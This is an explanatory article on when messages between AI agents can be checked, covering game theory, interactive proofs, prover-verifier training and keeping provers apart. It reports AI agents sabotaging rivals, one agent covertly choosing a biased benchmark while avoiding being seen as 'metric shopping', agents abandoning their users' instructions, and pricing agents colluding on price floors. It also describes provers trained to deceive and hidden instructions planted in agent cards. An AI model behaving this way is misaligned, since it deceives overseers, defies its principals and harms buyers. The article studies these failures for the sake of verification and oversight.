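# When Communication Between AI Agents Is Safe and Verifiable: Checkable Answers, Negotiation and the Design of Channels

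## What makes a message between AI agents safe or verifiable?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal and can send and receive messages. Agents write to one another to divide up work, check each other's results and bargain for the people who deployed them. The receiver can test some of what it is told but has to take the rest on trust. Game theory, the theory of proofs and a growing number of experiments bear on which messages a receiver can test and who is harmed when it misjudges one.

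Suppose agent B needs the factors of 8,051, and agent A sends back 83 and 97. B multiplies them and gets 8,051, which confirms the answer whether A is honest, careless or hostile. The same is true for a number with hundreds of digits. Finding its factors may be far beyond B's ability, but multiplying them is still easy.

Suppose agent A is selling agent B a block of computing time and writes, "I cannot go lower than 900." B can't check this claim by calculation. A may have instructions to accept 700, and would write the same sentence either way.

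B faces two separate difficulties on Tuesday. A's reservation value, the worst terms it would accept, is a fact that B cannot see. The price is a contested outcome, because the parties' interests conflict over it and no correct answer exists for anyone to check. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) draw a similar distinction for tasks that one agent hands to another. They define verifiability as how difficult and costly it is to validate a result, and subjectivity as how far success depends on preference rather than fact. A mathematical proof is highly verifiable, so an agent can delegate it without trusting whoever does the work. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so the delegating party needs either a trustworthy agent or expensive supervision.

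### Payoffs and equilibrium

Four terms help describe the difference between Monday and Tuesday more exactly. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A channel is any means by which one agent's output reaches another, including shared files and direct messages. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy.

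Suppose A and B now both sell the same item, which costs each of them 10. Ten customers buy from whichever agent is cheaper, and split evenly if the prices match. Each agent charges either 13 or 14, without seeing the other's choice. Payoffs are profits:

| | B charges 14 | B charges 13 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 14** | A 20, B 20 | A 0, B 30 |
| **A charges 13** | A 30, B 0 | A 15, B 15 |

If B charges 14, A earns 20 by charging 14 and 30 by charging 13. If B charges 13, A earns nothing by charging 14 and 15 by charging 13. So A does better at 13 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both charging 13 is the only equilibrium, even though each would earn 5 more if both charged 14.

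Now suppose A sends B a message beforehand saying "I will charge 14." The message costs nothing to send and binds neither agent, and B cannot verify it. Game theorists call this cheap talk. If B believes the message, its best reply is to charge 13, for a profit of 30. But 13 is also B's best reply if it doesn't believe the message, so in a single round the message changes nothing.

With different payoffs, the same kind of message is worth sending. Say A and B are colleagues choosing a file format, and each earns 1 if the formats match and 0 if they don't. A's message "I will use CSV" still has no direct effect on the payoffs, doesn't bind A and can't be verified. But A has no reason to lie, and B has a good reason to use CSV too.

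### Interests and checkability

Messages between agents, then, differ in how far the parties' interests agree and in how far the receiver can check the content. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems largely by interests: miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion where nobody wanted the agents to cooperate. It lists private information separately, as a risk factor that can cause trouble whatever the agents' incentives are. Keeping interests and information separate seems right, and it gives four combinations of shared or conflicting interests with checkable or uncheckable content.

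| | The receiver can check | The receiver cannot check, or only at great cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Interests agree** | A teammate reports a software bug, with steps that reproduce it | A teammate reports a fact that only it has seen |
| **Interests conflict** | Rivals time their programs on an agreed test | A seller writes "I cannot go lower" |

Experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggest that cooperative agents can have a verification problem and that some things can be verified between adversaries, at least for the company's own Claude models.

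In one of them, groups of four agents made a joint choice, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among them, each known to only one agent. All four wanted the right answer and had no reason to lie. Groups running the model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The task is hard for a group because an agent has to notice that its private fact matters, and the other three have to believe a lone dissenter about something they cannot look up.

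In the case of opposed agents, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and left each copy to find out about the others. In many runs, the agents sabotaged each other. In several runs with Mythos 5, however, they agreed to hold a performance tournament and let the winner keep the codebase. A rival can measure a program's running time for itself, so the agents had a checkable answer even though their instructions contradicted each other.

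Measurement made only part of the agents' dispute checkable. The rest shifted to the choice of test, which no measurement can settle. The agent working in Rust privately looked for a test that would appear neutral but still favour Rust, and in its reasoning it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

Haggling allows something similar. If A tells B that another buyer has offered 850, and attaches that buyer's signed offer, B can confirm that the offer exists. The signed offer is hard evidence, meaning a message that A could not have sent if its content were false, or whose falsity a check would reveal. It does not reveal A's own limit or whether the other buyer is a friend of A's principal.

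So checkability depends partly on how people set up the work. Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, which *DelegateEval* (2026), a study of how to evaluate platforms for service agents, also takes up. If a subtask would produce something too subjective or too complex to verify, the delegating agent keeps splitting it until every piece comes with an automated test, a formal proof or some other suitable check. This is good advice for software, but it helps much less with negotiating a price, because splitting a conflict of interest doesn't turn it into a question with a correct answer.

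### The channels agents use today

Agents do much of their work through tools, functions that let a model read or change something outside itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 MCP tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that act on the world, such as by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% to 65% of usage. The paper measured usage by downloads, which only indirectly reflect what agents did. A tool call becomes a channel between agents when another agent takes the resulting edit or email as input.

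Agents can message each other directly through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now hosts. Each agent posts an "agent card", which lists its skills and the address where it takes requests. Any other agent can look up the card, hand over a task and collect the result. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts supporters, a looser measure of use than traffic, but the protocol has been deployed. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes Huawei's phone assistant Celia handing long-running jobs to agents inside apps, and shopping agents dealing with merchants' agents over pricing and orders.

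Such a protocol standardises the exchange. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) divides A2A into three layers, for connection, shared format and shared meaning. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which has since merged into A2A, went further towards supporting bargaining. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), its messages carried types such as propose, accept, reject and counter. With all of this in place, B would know that A's "900" is a counter-offer, in which currency, and for what, but the format doesn't cover whether A could go lower.

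Forums are a looser kind of channel and can be far more public. Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and Meta bought it within weeks. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments on the site by about 185,000 active agents. Anthropic used a private forum to coordinate 45 agents hunting for software vulnerabilities. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each one was new and valid.

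Some agents send each other almost no direct messages. In a prototype by an engineer at Anthropic, each coding agent ran in its own container and shared only a code repository with the others. An agent claimed a task by placing a lock on it in the repository, and when stuck it often kept a running document of failed approaches and remaining work. Those locks and notes are also messages, though they aren't addressed to anyone.

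### Four things to verify

Calling a message "verified" can mean that its sender is known, that its content is true, that the sender kept a promise, or that the resulting outcome obeyed the rules. Each of these needs a different check, and passing one is little evidence of passing the others.

Readers of Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, could not verify which agent had written a post, or whether the writer was an agent or a person. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz gained access to credentials that would have let anyone pose as any agent on the site, and that he could also edit existing posts. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'* puts the number of exposed agent keys at 1.5 million. The site later fixed the flaw and reset the keys.

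Cryptographic signatures deal with much of this. Version 1.0 of A2A specifies how to sign an agent card and check the signature, although signing is optional, as *AgentRFC* (2026) points out. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), a valid signature shows a client that nobody has altered the card since the key holder signed it. The client must still decide whether to give the key holder any work. Ghumare also warns that the descriptions in a card can carry hidden instructions for the model reading them, and advises treating the whole card as untrusted input. A signature doesn't remove this risk, because a malicious publisher can sign such a card.

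If A signs every message in the haggle with a key B already knows, B can be sure that "I cannot go lower than 900" came from A, word for word, but learns nothing about whether A would take 700. On Monday, B could have accepted 83 and 97 even from an anonymous stranger, because B could check the numbers by multiplying them.

A promise can't be verified when it is made. If A writes "I will deliver by Friday", B has nothing to check yet, and by Friday B may already have paid. B can, however, examine a record of earlier promises. *DelegateEval* therefore treats promise-keeping as something to test over time, by checking whether agents continue to honour commitments through later tasks, feedback and changes in their environment.

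Two agents can exchange authentic and truthful messages, keep every promise, and still break a rule by closing a deal that one principal never authorised. Checking for this requires a statement of the rules and a record of what happened, which today's protocols provide only partly. According to the Linux Foundation, the payment standard that runs alongside A2A can capture cryptographic evidence that the user consented to a purchase, which covers one important rule. But *AgentRFC* finds that MCP has no mandatory audit trail, and *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* reports that none of the four official example extensions to A2A addresses governance.

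### Safe for whom?

An obvious concern is that the receiver will believe a false message. Anthropic tested this by having a listener agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy held near 0.85 while the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. The test was fairly gentle because three of the four scouts were honest. A receiver with a single source would have no other reports to check it against.

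A message can also be safe for the receiver but bad for the sender's own principal. If A replies to B's haggling with "my limit is actually 700", B gets a true and useful message, and A's principal may lose up to 200. The programming tournament ended in a similar way. The losing agents gave the codebase to the Rust agent, abandoning the instructions of users who had asked for Go or TypeScript. The measurements may have been flawless, but those users had not agreed to a tournament.

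Messages between agents can also affect outsiders, who neither send nor receive them. In the pricing game above, the ten customers pay 130 in total when both agents charge 13, and 140 when both charge 14, so they are better off if the sellers cannot coordinate. Anthropic ran a repeated pricing game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit, and gave them a private back-channel. By the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. In one of the opening messages, an agent correctly wrote that "wholesale is 10 for all of us". A receiver and its principal could both have authenticated that message, confirmed its content and profited from it, and only the buyers would have lost. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents continued to match each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

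## Why can a checkable answer be accepted from an agent nobody trusts?

A receiver can accept 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051 from an anonymous stranger because it can check them by multiplying, which is much easier than finding them. Many problems have answers that are easier to check than to find. Solving a hard sudoku takes a search, while checking a finished grid takes one pass over the rows, columns and boxes. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a certificate, such as the finished grid, that a receiver can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n², rather than exponentially.

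The prover asserts an answer, and the verifier tests it. A good test is complete, meaning that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim. It is also sound, meaning that no prover can get a false claim accepted except with small probability. The highest such probability is the soundness error. *Interactive proofs*, a Princeton textbook chapter, requires only that true claims pass at least 2/3 of the time and false ones at most 1/3. The verifier can then reduce both kinds of error exponentially by repeating the test with fresh random choices and taking the majority verdict.

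Trust in the prover is unnecessary because soundness has to hold against every strategy a prover could use, even if the prover is hostile, has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the test works. The verifier therefore doesn't have to assume anything about the prover's motives, but it still has to trust the test and its own ability to carry it out.

### Freivalds' test

In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple test of this kind for products of square matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a prover sends an n × n matrix C and claims that it equals the product AB. The verifier picks a random column r of n zeros and ones, computes Br, multiplies A by the result to get A(Br), and separately computes Cr. If C equals AB, then A(Br) and Cr always agree. The test multiplies a matrix by a column three times, at about n² steps each, so it takes about 3n² steps,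 while computing AB by the schoolbook method takes about n³.

Let A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[0,1],[1,0]], written row by row. The true product is [[2,1],[4,3]], but the prover sends C = [[2,1],[4,5]], with a 5 in place of the 3. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | C passes |
| (1,0) | (0,1) | (2,4) | (2,4) | C passes |
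| (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,3) | (1,5) | Error exposed |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | (3,7) | (3,9) | Error exposed |

The wrong entry is in the second column of C, so it affects Cr only when the second entry of r is 1, which means half of the vectors reveal the error.

For larger matrices the argument is nearly the same. Suppose C is wrong in row i and column j, and fix every entry of r except the j-th. Switching that entry from 0 to 1 changes the i-th entry of A(Br) − Cr by the size of the error. The error isn't zero, so the i-th entry can't be zero both times. The possible vectors therefore pair off, and at least one in each pair exposes the false product. A false claim passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent rounds with probability less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 6 billion steps, compared with a trillion for schoolbook multiplication.

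A mismatch proves that the product is false, because with exact arithmetic a correct product never produces one. A match is only evidence that the product is correct, and its strength depends on how often the prover submits false products as well as on the test. If 99 of every 100 products are false, a one-round test could let through about 50 false products for each true one. After 20 rounds, it would let through at most about one false product for every 10,000 true ones. An agent that can easily submit millions of false products would still get a few past 20 rounds, so a verifier facing such an agent should run more rounds, each of which halves the error.

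The verifier also has to choose r after receiving C. A prover that knew r would be (1,0) could write anything in the second column.

### What interaction adds

In Freivalds' test the prover sends one message, while in an interactive proof the verifier asks a series of questions. Asking questions does not by itself let the verifier check more than it could from a single message. *Interactive proofs* explains that if the verifier's questions involve no randomness, the prover can work them all out in advance and write down the whole conversation. The transcript is then an ordinary certificate, like those for NP problems.

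Random questions change this. In the chapter's example, Marla tells Arthur that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours one of each, deciding at random which goes on the left, and then asks her which is which. If she is guessing, she has a one in two chance of being right each time, and her chance of being right all 50 times in 50 repetitions is less than one in a quadrillion.

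The same trick can establish a fact that has no obvious certificate. Two networks are isomorphic if renumbering the nodes of one gives the other, so a prover can show that they are isomorphic by sending the renumbering. To test a claim that they aren't, the verifier secretly picks one of the two networks, scrambles its numbering, shows the prover the result and asks which network it came from. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the networks aren't isomorphic, but if they are, the scrambled copy contains no clue and any prover is wrong half the time.

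In 1990, researchers proved a surprising result, IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that a verifier can settle quickly through such a conversation. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One half of the theorem, that every question in IP is also in PSPACE, is fairly easy to prove, because a computer with that much memory can work through all possible conversations and calculate how well the best prover would do.

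The other half turns logic into algebra. Take the formula "x or y", which is true for three of the four ways to set x and y. The polynomial p(X,Y) = X + Y − XY equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so adding up its four values gives 3. Now suppose a prover claims that the total is 4:

1. The verifier asks for the sum of p over both values of Y, as a polynomial in X. The honest reply is X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs them to add up to 4, so it has to send something else, such as the constant 2.
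2. The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 5, and substitutes it for X. The honest polynomial gives 6 there and the false one gives 2. The prover now has to defend a new false claim, that p(5,0) + p(5,1) = 2.
3. The verifier repeats the procedure for Y. It then has a number for each variable, so it calculates p at that one point itself and compares.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each random number gives a lying prover at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection, or about 2% over the two rounds. A verifier could check these four cases by hand, but with 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ cases and still only 100 rounds. The full proof extends the method to formulas that alternate between "for every" and "there is", which can express every problem in PSPACE.

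The prover's work can be enormous. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, writes that in theory a phone can monitor an untrusted supercomputer, but that the prover in early implementations would have needed trillions of years. Proving now takes little enough computation for real use, though it still takes a fairly large amount. Many practical systems also use a weaker kind of proof called an "argument". False proofs exist for these systems, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing, so soundness also depends on the prover's computing power being limited. *iSMC* (2026) is a model checker, a program that tests whether a system's design has some stated property. It stays closer to the original theorem by certifying its results with interactive proofs.

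### Verifiers that learn

No known test checks an argument in English the way Freivalds' test checks a matrix product. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed that two neural networks could learn something like one. The prover tries to convince the verifier of a particular answer to a yes-or-no question, whether or not it is correct, while the verifier tries to answer correctly. Since the prover would argue for its answer either way, the verifier gains only from messages that it can check for itself. The order of moves also matters. The games with good equilibria include ones where the verifier first commits to a way of judging and the prover then finds its best reply, so a verifier with an exploitable rule does badly.

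*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tried this with language models and grade-school maths problems. Training rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately, which is encouraging because the training never involved them. But they judged the sneaky prover's work less accurately, so the training had also made that prover better at deceiving people.

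The prover trained this way also solved fewer problems, about 60% against 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, seem to have removed most of it by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. This pair scored 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game's prover wrote proofs without reasoning first, which could explain some of its lower score. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

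A trained verifier offers a much weaker guarantee than Freivalds' test. Kirchner and colleagues required their verifier to resist only provers from the same family of models, and in practice they could try only a limited set of attacks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes methods that limit false acceptance for every prover strategy from those that limit only the average error over some set of tasks. By that standard, *Self-Proving Models* (Amit and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger guarantee. Its model learns to convince a fixed verifier that people wrote by hand, so soundness holds against any prover, and only the model's success at convincing the verifier is an average. However, this approach requires a task for which someone can write such a verifier.

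Other work accepts a weaker guarantee in order to cover more questions. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained verifiers to question one or more stronger provers, and tested them on a toy network problem and on checking code. *Trust but Verify* (2026) applies off-the-shelf models to expert-level questions and uses the verifier's verdict to decide whether to report or withhold an answer. That seems a sensible use for a fallible verifier. Using a person as the verifier, as in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adds a further problem, because classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly.

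### Does discussion help agents that share a goal?

Evidence is mixed on whether talking helps agents on the same team, even though they have little reason to deceive each other. Whether talking helps seems to depend largely on whether something outside the conversation can check what they come up with.

Ann, Liu and Tan (*The Interaction Tax*, 2026) gave models from three companies eleven optimisation tasks with automatic scoring. Two of the tasks had a strict rule. In the knapsack task, an agent picks valuable items without going over a weight limit. In the other, it picks as many numbers as it can from 1 to 100 with no three evenly spaced, such as 3, 7 and 11. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, keeping the best of eight separate attempts, produced no valid answer to either task in 15 runs of each. When one copy of the model criticised the solution and another revised it, 47% of knapsack runs and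 73% of number-picking runs ended in a valid answer.

Critique did worse on two tasks where nearly any well-formed answer earned some score. The first round of critique made the solution worse in 17 of 30 runs (57%). The conference abstract of *The Interaction Tax* calls such tasks "open-ended", but the term fits loosely, because one of them is to find a polynomial whose largest value is as small as possible, and a program can score that exactly. Ann and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to writing, planning or dialogue.

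Their explanation is that critique helps if a model can find the fault. Adding up the weights is enough to spot an overloaded knapsack, while finding three evenly spaced numbers may require checking many combinations. The results of debates between different companies' models fit this explanation. These debates produced valid knapsacks in 10 of 10 runs, against 2 of 10 for debates between copies of one model. On the number-picking task, they succeeded in 0 of 10 runs, against 6 of 10 for the copies. The 73% fits less well, because in that case critique helped most on the task whose faults are supposedly hard to find.

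Ann and colleagues also argue that agents that read each other's complete solutions converge, and so lose the variety that makes combining different models worthwhile. This is plausible, but their measurements support it only in part. The average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 when a model merged independent proposals, but it was 0.312 in debates. The measured benefit of variety also nearly disappears when one of the three tasks used to estimate it is excluded.

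Sharing complete solutions appears to have worked very well on EinsteinArena, a public site where AI agents work on open mathematical problems (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*). Each problem has a forum, a leaderboard and a verifier that any agent can download. By May 2026 agents had set 11 new records there. One was for the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere without overlapping. The record had stood at 582 for roughly 40 years before recent work raised it to 593, and agents on the site then raised it to 604. A computer can check the 604 spheres quickly by comparing about 182,000 pairs.

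One agent on the site found a promising arrangement of 594 spheres that still overlapped slightly. Another took it from the leaderboard and shrank the overlaps almost to zero. It then noticed that the numbers describing the arrangement were close to integers, and rounding them produced an exactly valid solution. The researchers then had agents extend the method to 604 spheres. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) also credits EinsteinArena with the advance and notes that another multi-agent system later reported exact 604-point arrangements.

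This is a case history, so it can't show how the same agents would have done without the forum. The forum likely succeeded in part because the leaderboard keeps the best solution so far. An agent that follows a bad suggestion wastes its own time but can't make the record worse. In one of Ann and colleagues' tasks, by contrast, debating models reached a good answer in the second round and lost it in the third.

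Anthropic's hunt for software vulnerabilities doesn't separate the value of letting agents talk from the value of letting them choose where to look. Its 45 coordinated agents, which communicated through a forum, found 266 vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, while agents working independently found 21. But the coordinated agents used 27 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), against 6.5 million for the independent agents. They could also search anywhere, whereas Anthropic had told the independent agents to focus on each project's core directories. About half of the 266 were outside those directories. Counting only the core code, Anthropic judges that the two methods used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability. The coordinated agents used their freedom well, building tools and specialising in particular kinds of flaw, but they found only 12 of the independent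 agents' 21 vulnerabilities.

When each agent knows something the others don't, some communication is unavoidable. But in Anthropic's hidden-profile test, which involves joint choices such as hiring, even the best groups did worse than a single agent with all the facts. Giving one agent every fact, where possible, is probably better than a discussion. Anthropic notes that human groups fail in much the same way, by talking mostly about what everyone already knows. Making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter would help, but it would also make them easier to lie to.

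Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, split the clues to a logic puzzle between two agents, who had to move objects into the right bins. Some agents could ask for clues, some could volunteer them, some could do both and some could do neither. The researchers also added a simple verifier, a program that compares each proposed move with the rules, the earlier messages and the clues the agent already has. These are the success rates for the model Llama 3.1 8B:

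| What the agents could do | No verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and tell, with step-by-step reasoning | 59% | 89% |
| Only ask, with step-by-step reasoning | 57% | 83% |
| Only tell, with step-by-step reasoning | 37% | 65% |
| Neither, with step-by-step reasoning | 38% | 54% |
| Neither, without step-by-step reasoning | 85% | 94% |

The most successful agents neither talked nor reasoned. They had learned common patterns of moves in training, and otherwise kept trying until something worked. That strategy is fine when a wrong move wastes only one turn, but it would be terrible for an agent that sends payments. When paired with people, silent agents needed about as many steps as talkative ones but made nearly twice as many rejected placements, and their partners found them more confusing. Talking was often wasteful too. Without the verifier, 79% of the clues from agents that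 could only share information were redundant. The verifier raised success by 10 to 40 percentage points in every setting, so it was a more dependable aid than discussion.

### What can go wrong after a check succeeds

A check covers only the claim as written. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem someone typed, but not that this is the theorem the mathematician had in mind. Outside mathematics and software, there may be no quick check. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how an AI agent called Co-Scientist proposed three existing drugs as treatments for liver scarring. Two of them worked in tests on live human liver cells, but neither of the two drugs chosen by the researcher Gary Peltz did. Reading the proposals more carefully would not have revealed this. Someone had to run the tests, and cells take the same time to grow however fast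 agents produce ideas.

The checker may also be wrong. On EinsteinArena, the difference between a valid and an invalid arrangement of spheres can be smaller than the rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic. Bianchi and colleagues had to rewrite that verifier after launch to work with 80 digits, and they report that they often had to strengthen others because agents optimise so hard against the score. They argue for keeping verifiers public so that anyone can reproduce the results. Publishing the code doesn't weaken a test like Freivalds', as long as the random choices stay secret until the agent has submitted its answer. But if a verifier has the same bug on every run, an agent that has downloaded the code can search for it in private, with no limit on attempts.

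Even a perfect check only rules out false answers. A report of a software vulnerability can be true and reproducible, and still help an attacker. The sender can also choose among true answers for its own reasons. Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a flight that costs less than 500 and lands before noon. Twenty flights qualify, and the agent returns the one that earns it a commission. The traveller can confirm that the price and arrival time meet the request, but not that the agent chose the flight in the traveller's interest. Asking for the cheapest such flight would prevent this, but then the traveller has to verify that no cheaper one exists, which the details of a single flight can't show.

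## When must agents under examination be kept apart?

Two suspects tell the police that they were having dinner together when a warehouse burned down. If a detective questions them in the same room, the second suspect only has to repeat what the first one says. In separate rooms, the detective can ask the first suspect who paid, where they sat and what the waiter looked like, and then ask the second about one of those details. Even if they rehearsed their story, neither knows what the detective has asked the other.

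If the suspects' answers match, their story could still be false, because they may have rehearsed the right details. The detective would do better to ask about details that can be checked against something else, such as the restaurant's floor plan. Computer scientists have built similar tests for provers and have worked out how much it helps to keep the provers apart.

### What a second prover adds

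Suppose a prover claims that it can colour the nodes of a network with three colours so that linked nodes never match. The network has four nodes, each linked to the other three, so it needs four colours and the claim is false. Anyone can check a network this small by hand, but in a very large one the verifier might have to pick a link at random and ask for the colours of its two ends. A single prover can answer "red and blue" every time, and the verifier will never catch it.

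Two provers who can't talk to each other face a harder test:

1. The verifier picks a link at random and asks the first prover for the colours of both ends.
2. It picks one of those two ends at random and asks the second prover for that node's colour.
3. It accepts if the first prover named two different colours and the second prover's answer matches.

The second prover sees one node and doesn't know which link it came from, so it can do no better than choose a colour for each node in advance. Any such list gives the same colour to at least one pair of linked nodes, and the verifier picks that link one time in six. The first prover then has to name two different colours for its ends, so at least one contradicts the second prover's list. The verifier has at least an even chance of asking the second prover about that node, so each round exposes the false claim with probability at least 1/12.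 One round is a weak test, but the provers' chance of surviving 100 rounds is only about 1 in 6,000.

The provers may plan together as much as they like beforehand. Babai, Fortnow and Lund use a similar cross-check in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, and point out that it works even if the provers talk between rounds. The provers need to be kept apart only from when the first receives its question until the second has answered. Two copies of the same AI model can serve as the provers, because their shared training amounts to planning beforehand, which the test allows.

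A lone prover can adapt each answer to earlier questions, but the second prover can't, so it has to answer as if reading from a document written in advance. This lets the verifier check documents that are far too long to read. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have certificates, as in NP, except that a certificate may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For example, a short program might describe a network of 2¹⁰⁰ nodes by computing whether any two given nodes are linked. A three-colouring of that network would have more than 10³⁰ entries.

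In 1990 Babai and colleagues proved that a quick verifier with two separated provers can check every question in NEXP, and that adding more provers doesn't let it check any others. Their proof turns the certificate and the conditions on it into polynomials, because a verifier that checked random links in the certificate would probably miss a single bad one among an astronomical number of good ones. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at nearly every point, so a certificate that breaks even one condition gives wrong values almost everywhere, and a few random questions are likely to find one.

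If the provers can talk freely during the test, they amount to a single prover, and the verifier can check only problems in PSPACE. NEXP contains all of PSPACE and is probably much larger. Babai and colleagues showed that two provers let a verifier check some answers that no quick program could find. They couldn't show this for one prover, because nobody had proved that PSPACE contains a problem no quick program can solve.

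### How much leakage a test can survive

One leaked bit is enough to ruin the colouring test. The provers prepare two lists of colours. In the first list, nodes 1 and 2 are the only linked nodes that share a colour, and in the second, only nodes 3 and 4 do. If the verifier asks the first prover about the link between nodes 1 and 2, that prover signals the other to use the second list. Otherwise, it signals the first list. The link being checked then always has two different colours, so the provers pass every time.

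Other tests can tolerate some leakage. In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage*, Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall (2026) proved that every problem in NEXP has a two-prover test that still works when a limited number of bits leak. The limit can be any fixed power of the problem's size, as long as the test's designer knows it in advance.

The central step is to replace communication with guessing. Suppose two provers can get a false claim accepted with probability p if they exchange l bits during the test. If they can't communicate during the test, they can draw l random bits together beforehand and use these as a script of the messages they would have exchanged. During the test, each prover compares its own part of the script with what it would really have sent, and gives up if they differ. The script is right with probability 1/2ˡ, and when it is, the provers do as well as they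 would have by talking. They therefore succeed without communicating with probability at least p/2ˡ. Provers who are kept apart can succeed with probability at most s, the test's soundness error, so p is at most 2ˡ × s.

For example, if the soundness error is 1/1000 and the provers leak 3 bits, there are eight possible scripts, and their chance of cheating successfully is at most 8/1000. With 10 bits the limit is 1,024/1000, which guarantees nothing. In one round of the colouring test the soundness error is 11/12, so even one bit raises the limit above 1.

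The verifier can make up for a leak by starting with a much smaller soundness error. Asadi and colleagues do this by putting many copies of a test into one long question and accepting only if the provers pass all of them. The error then falls exponentially with the number of copies, so enough copies will more than offset the factor of 2ˡ. However, the questions and answers grow in proportion to the leak. The questions must also be longer than the leak, because otherwise one prover could forward its question to the other.

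This result is more useful for small accidental leaks than for agents that share a chat. A message of 200 plain-text characters can carry 1,400 bits, so the verifier would need a soundness error well below 1/2¹⁴⁰⁰. Such a test exists by the theorem, but turning off the chat would be easier.

### Leaks through the examiner

A verifier can also accidentally carry messages between the provers. Crépeau and Yang (2017), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, found that some published protocols for zero-knowledge proofs allow this. Such proofs are supposed to convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Crépeau and Yang consider the protocols' soundness claims "seriously in doubt, if not plain wrong".

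A small change to the colouring test shows how this can happen. Suppose the verifier always asks the second prover about whichever end the first prover called red. The second prover can then say "red" every time, and the pair will pass on any network. The provers never spoke to each other, but the second could infer the first's answer from the question. Crépeau and Yang (2018), in *Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs*, call this contamination and say it is why verifiers usually don't let one prover's answers influence later questions. An AI agent investigating an incident could easily make the same mistake by asking, "Your colleague says the backup failed at noon. Is that right?"

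Timing can carry information too. If the verifier writes to the second prover sooner after some of the first prover's answers than after others, the second prover can learn something about those answers from the delay. Babai and colleagues suggest fixing the time and order of every message in advance, which doesn't reduce what the verifier can check.

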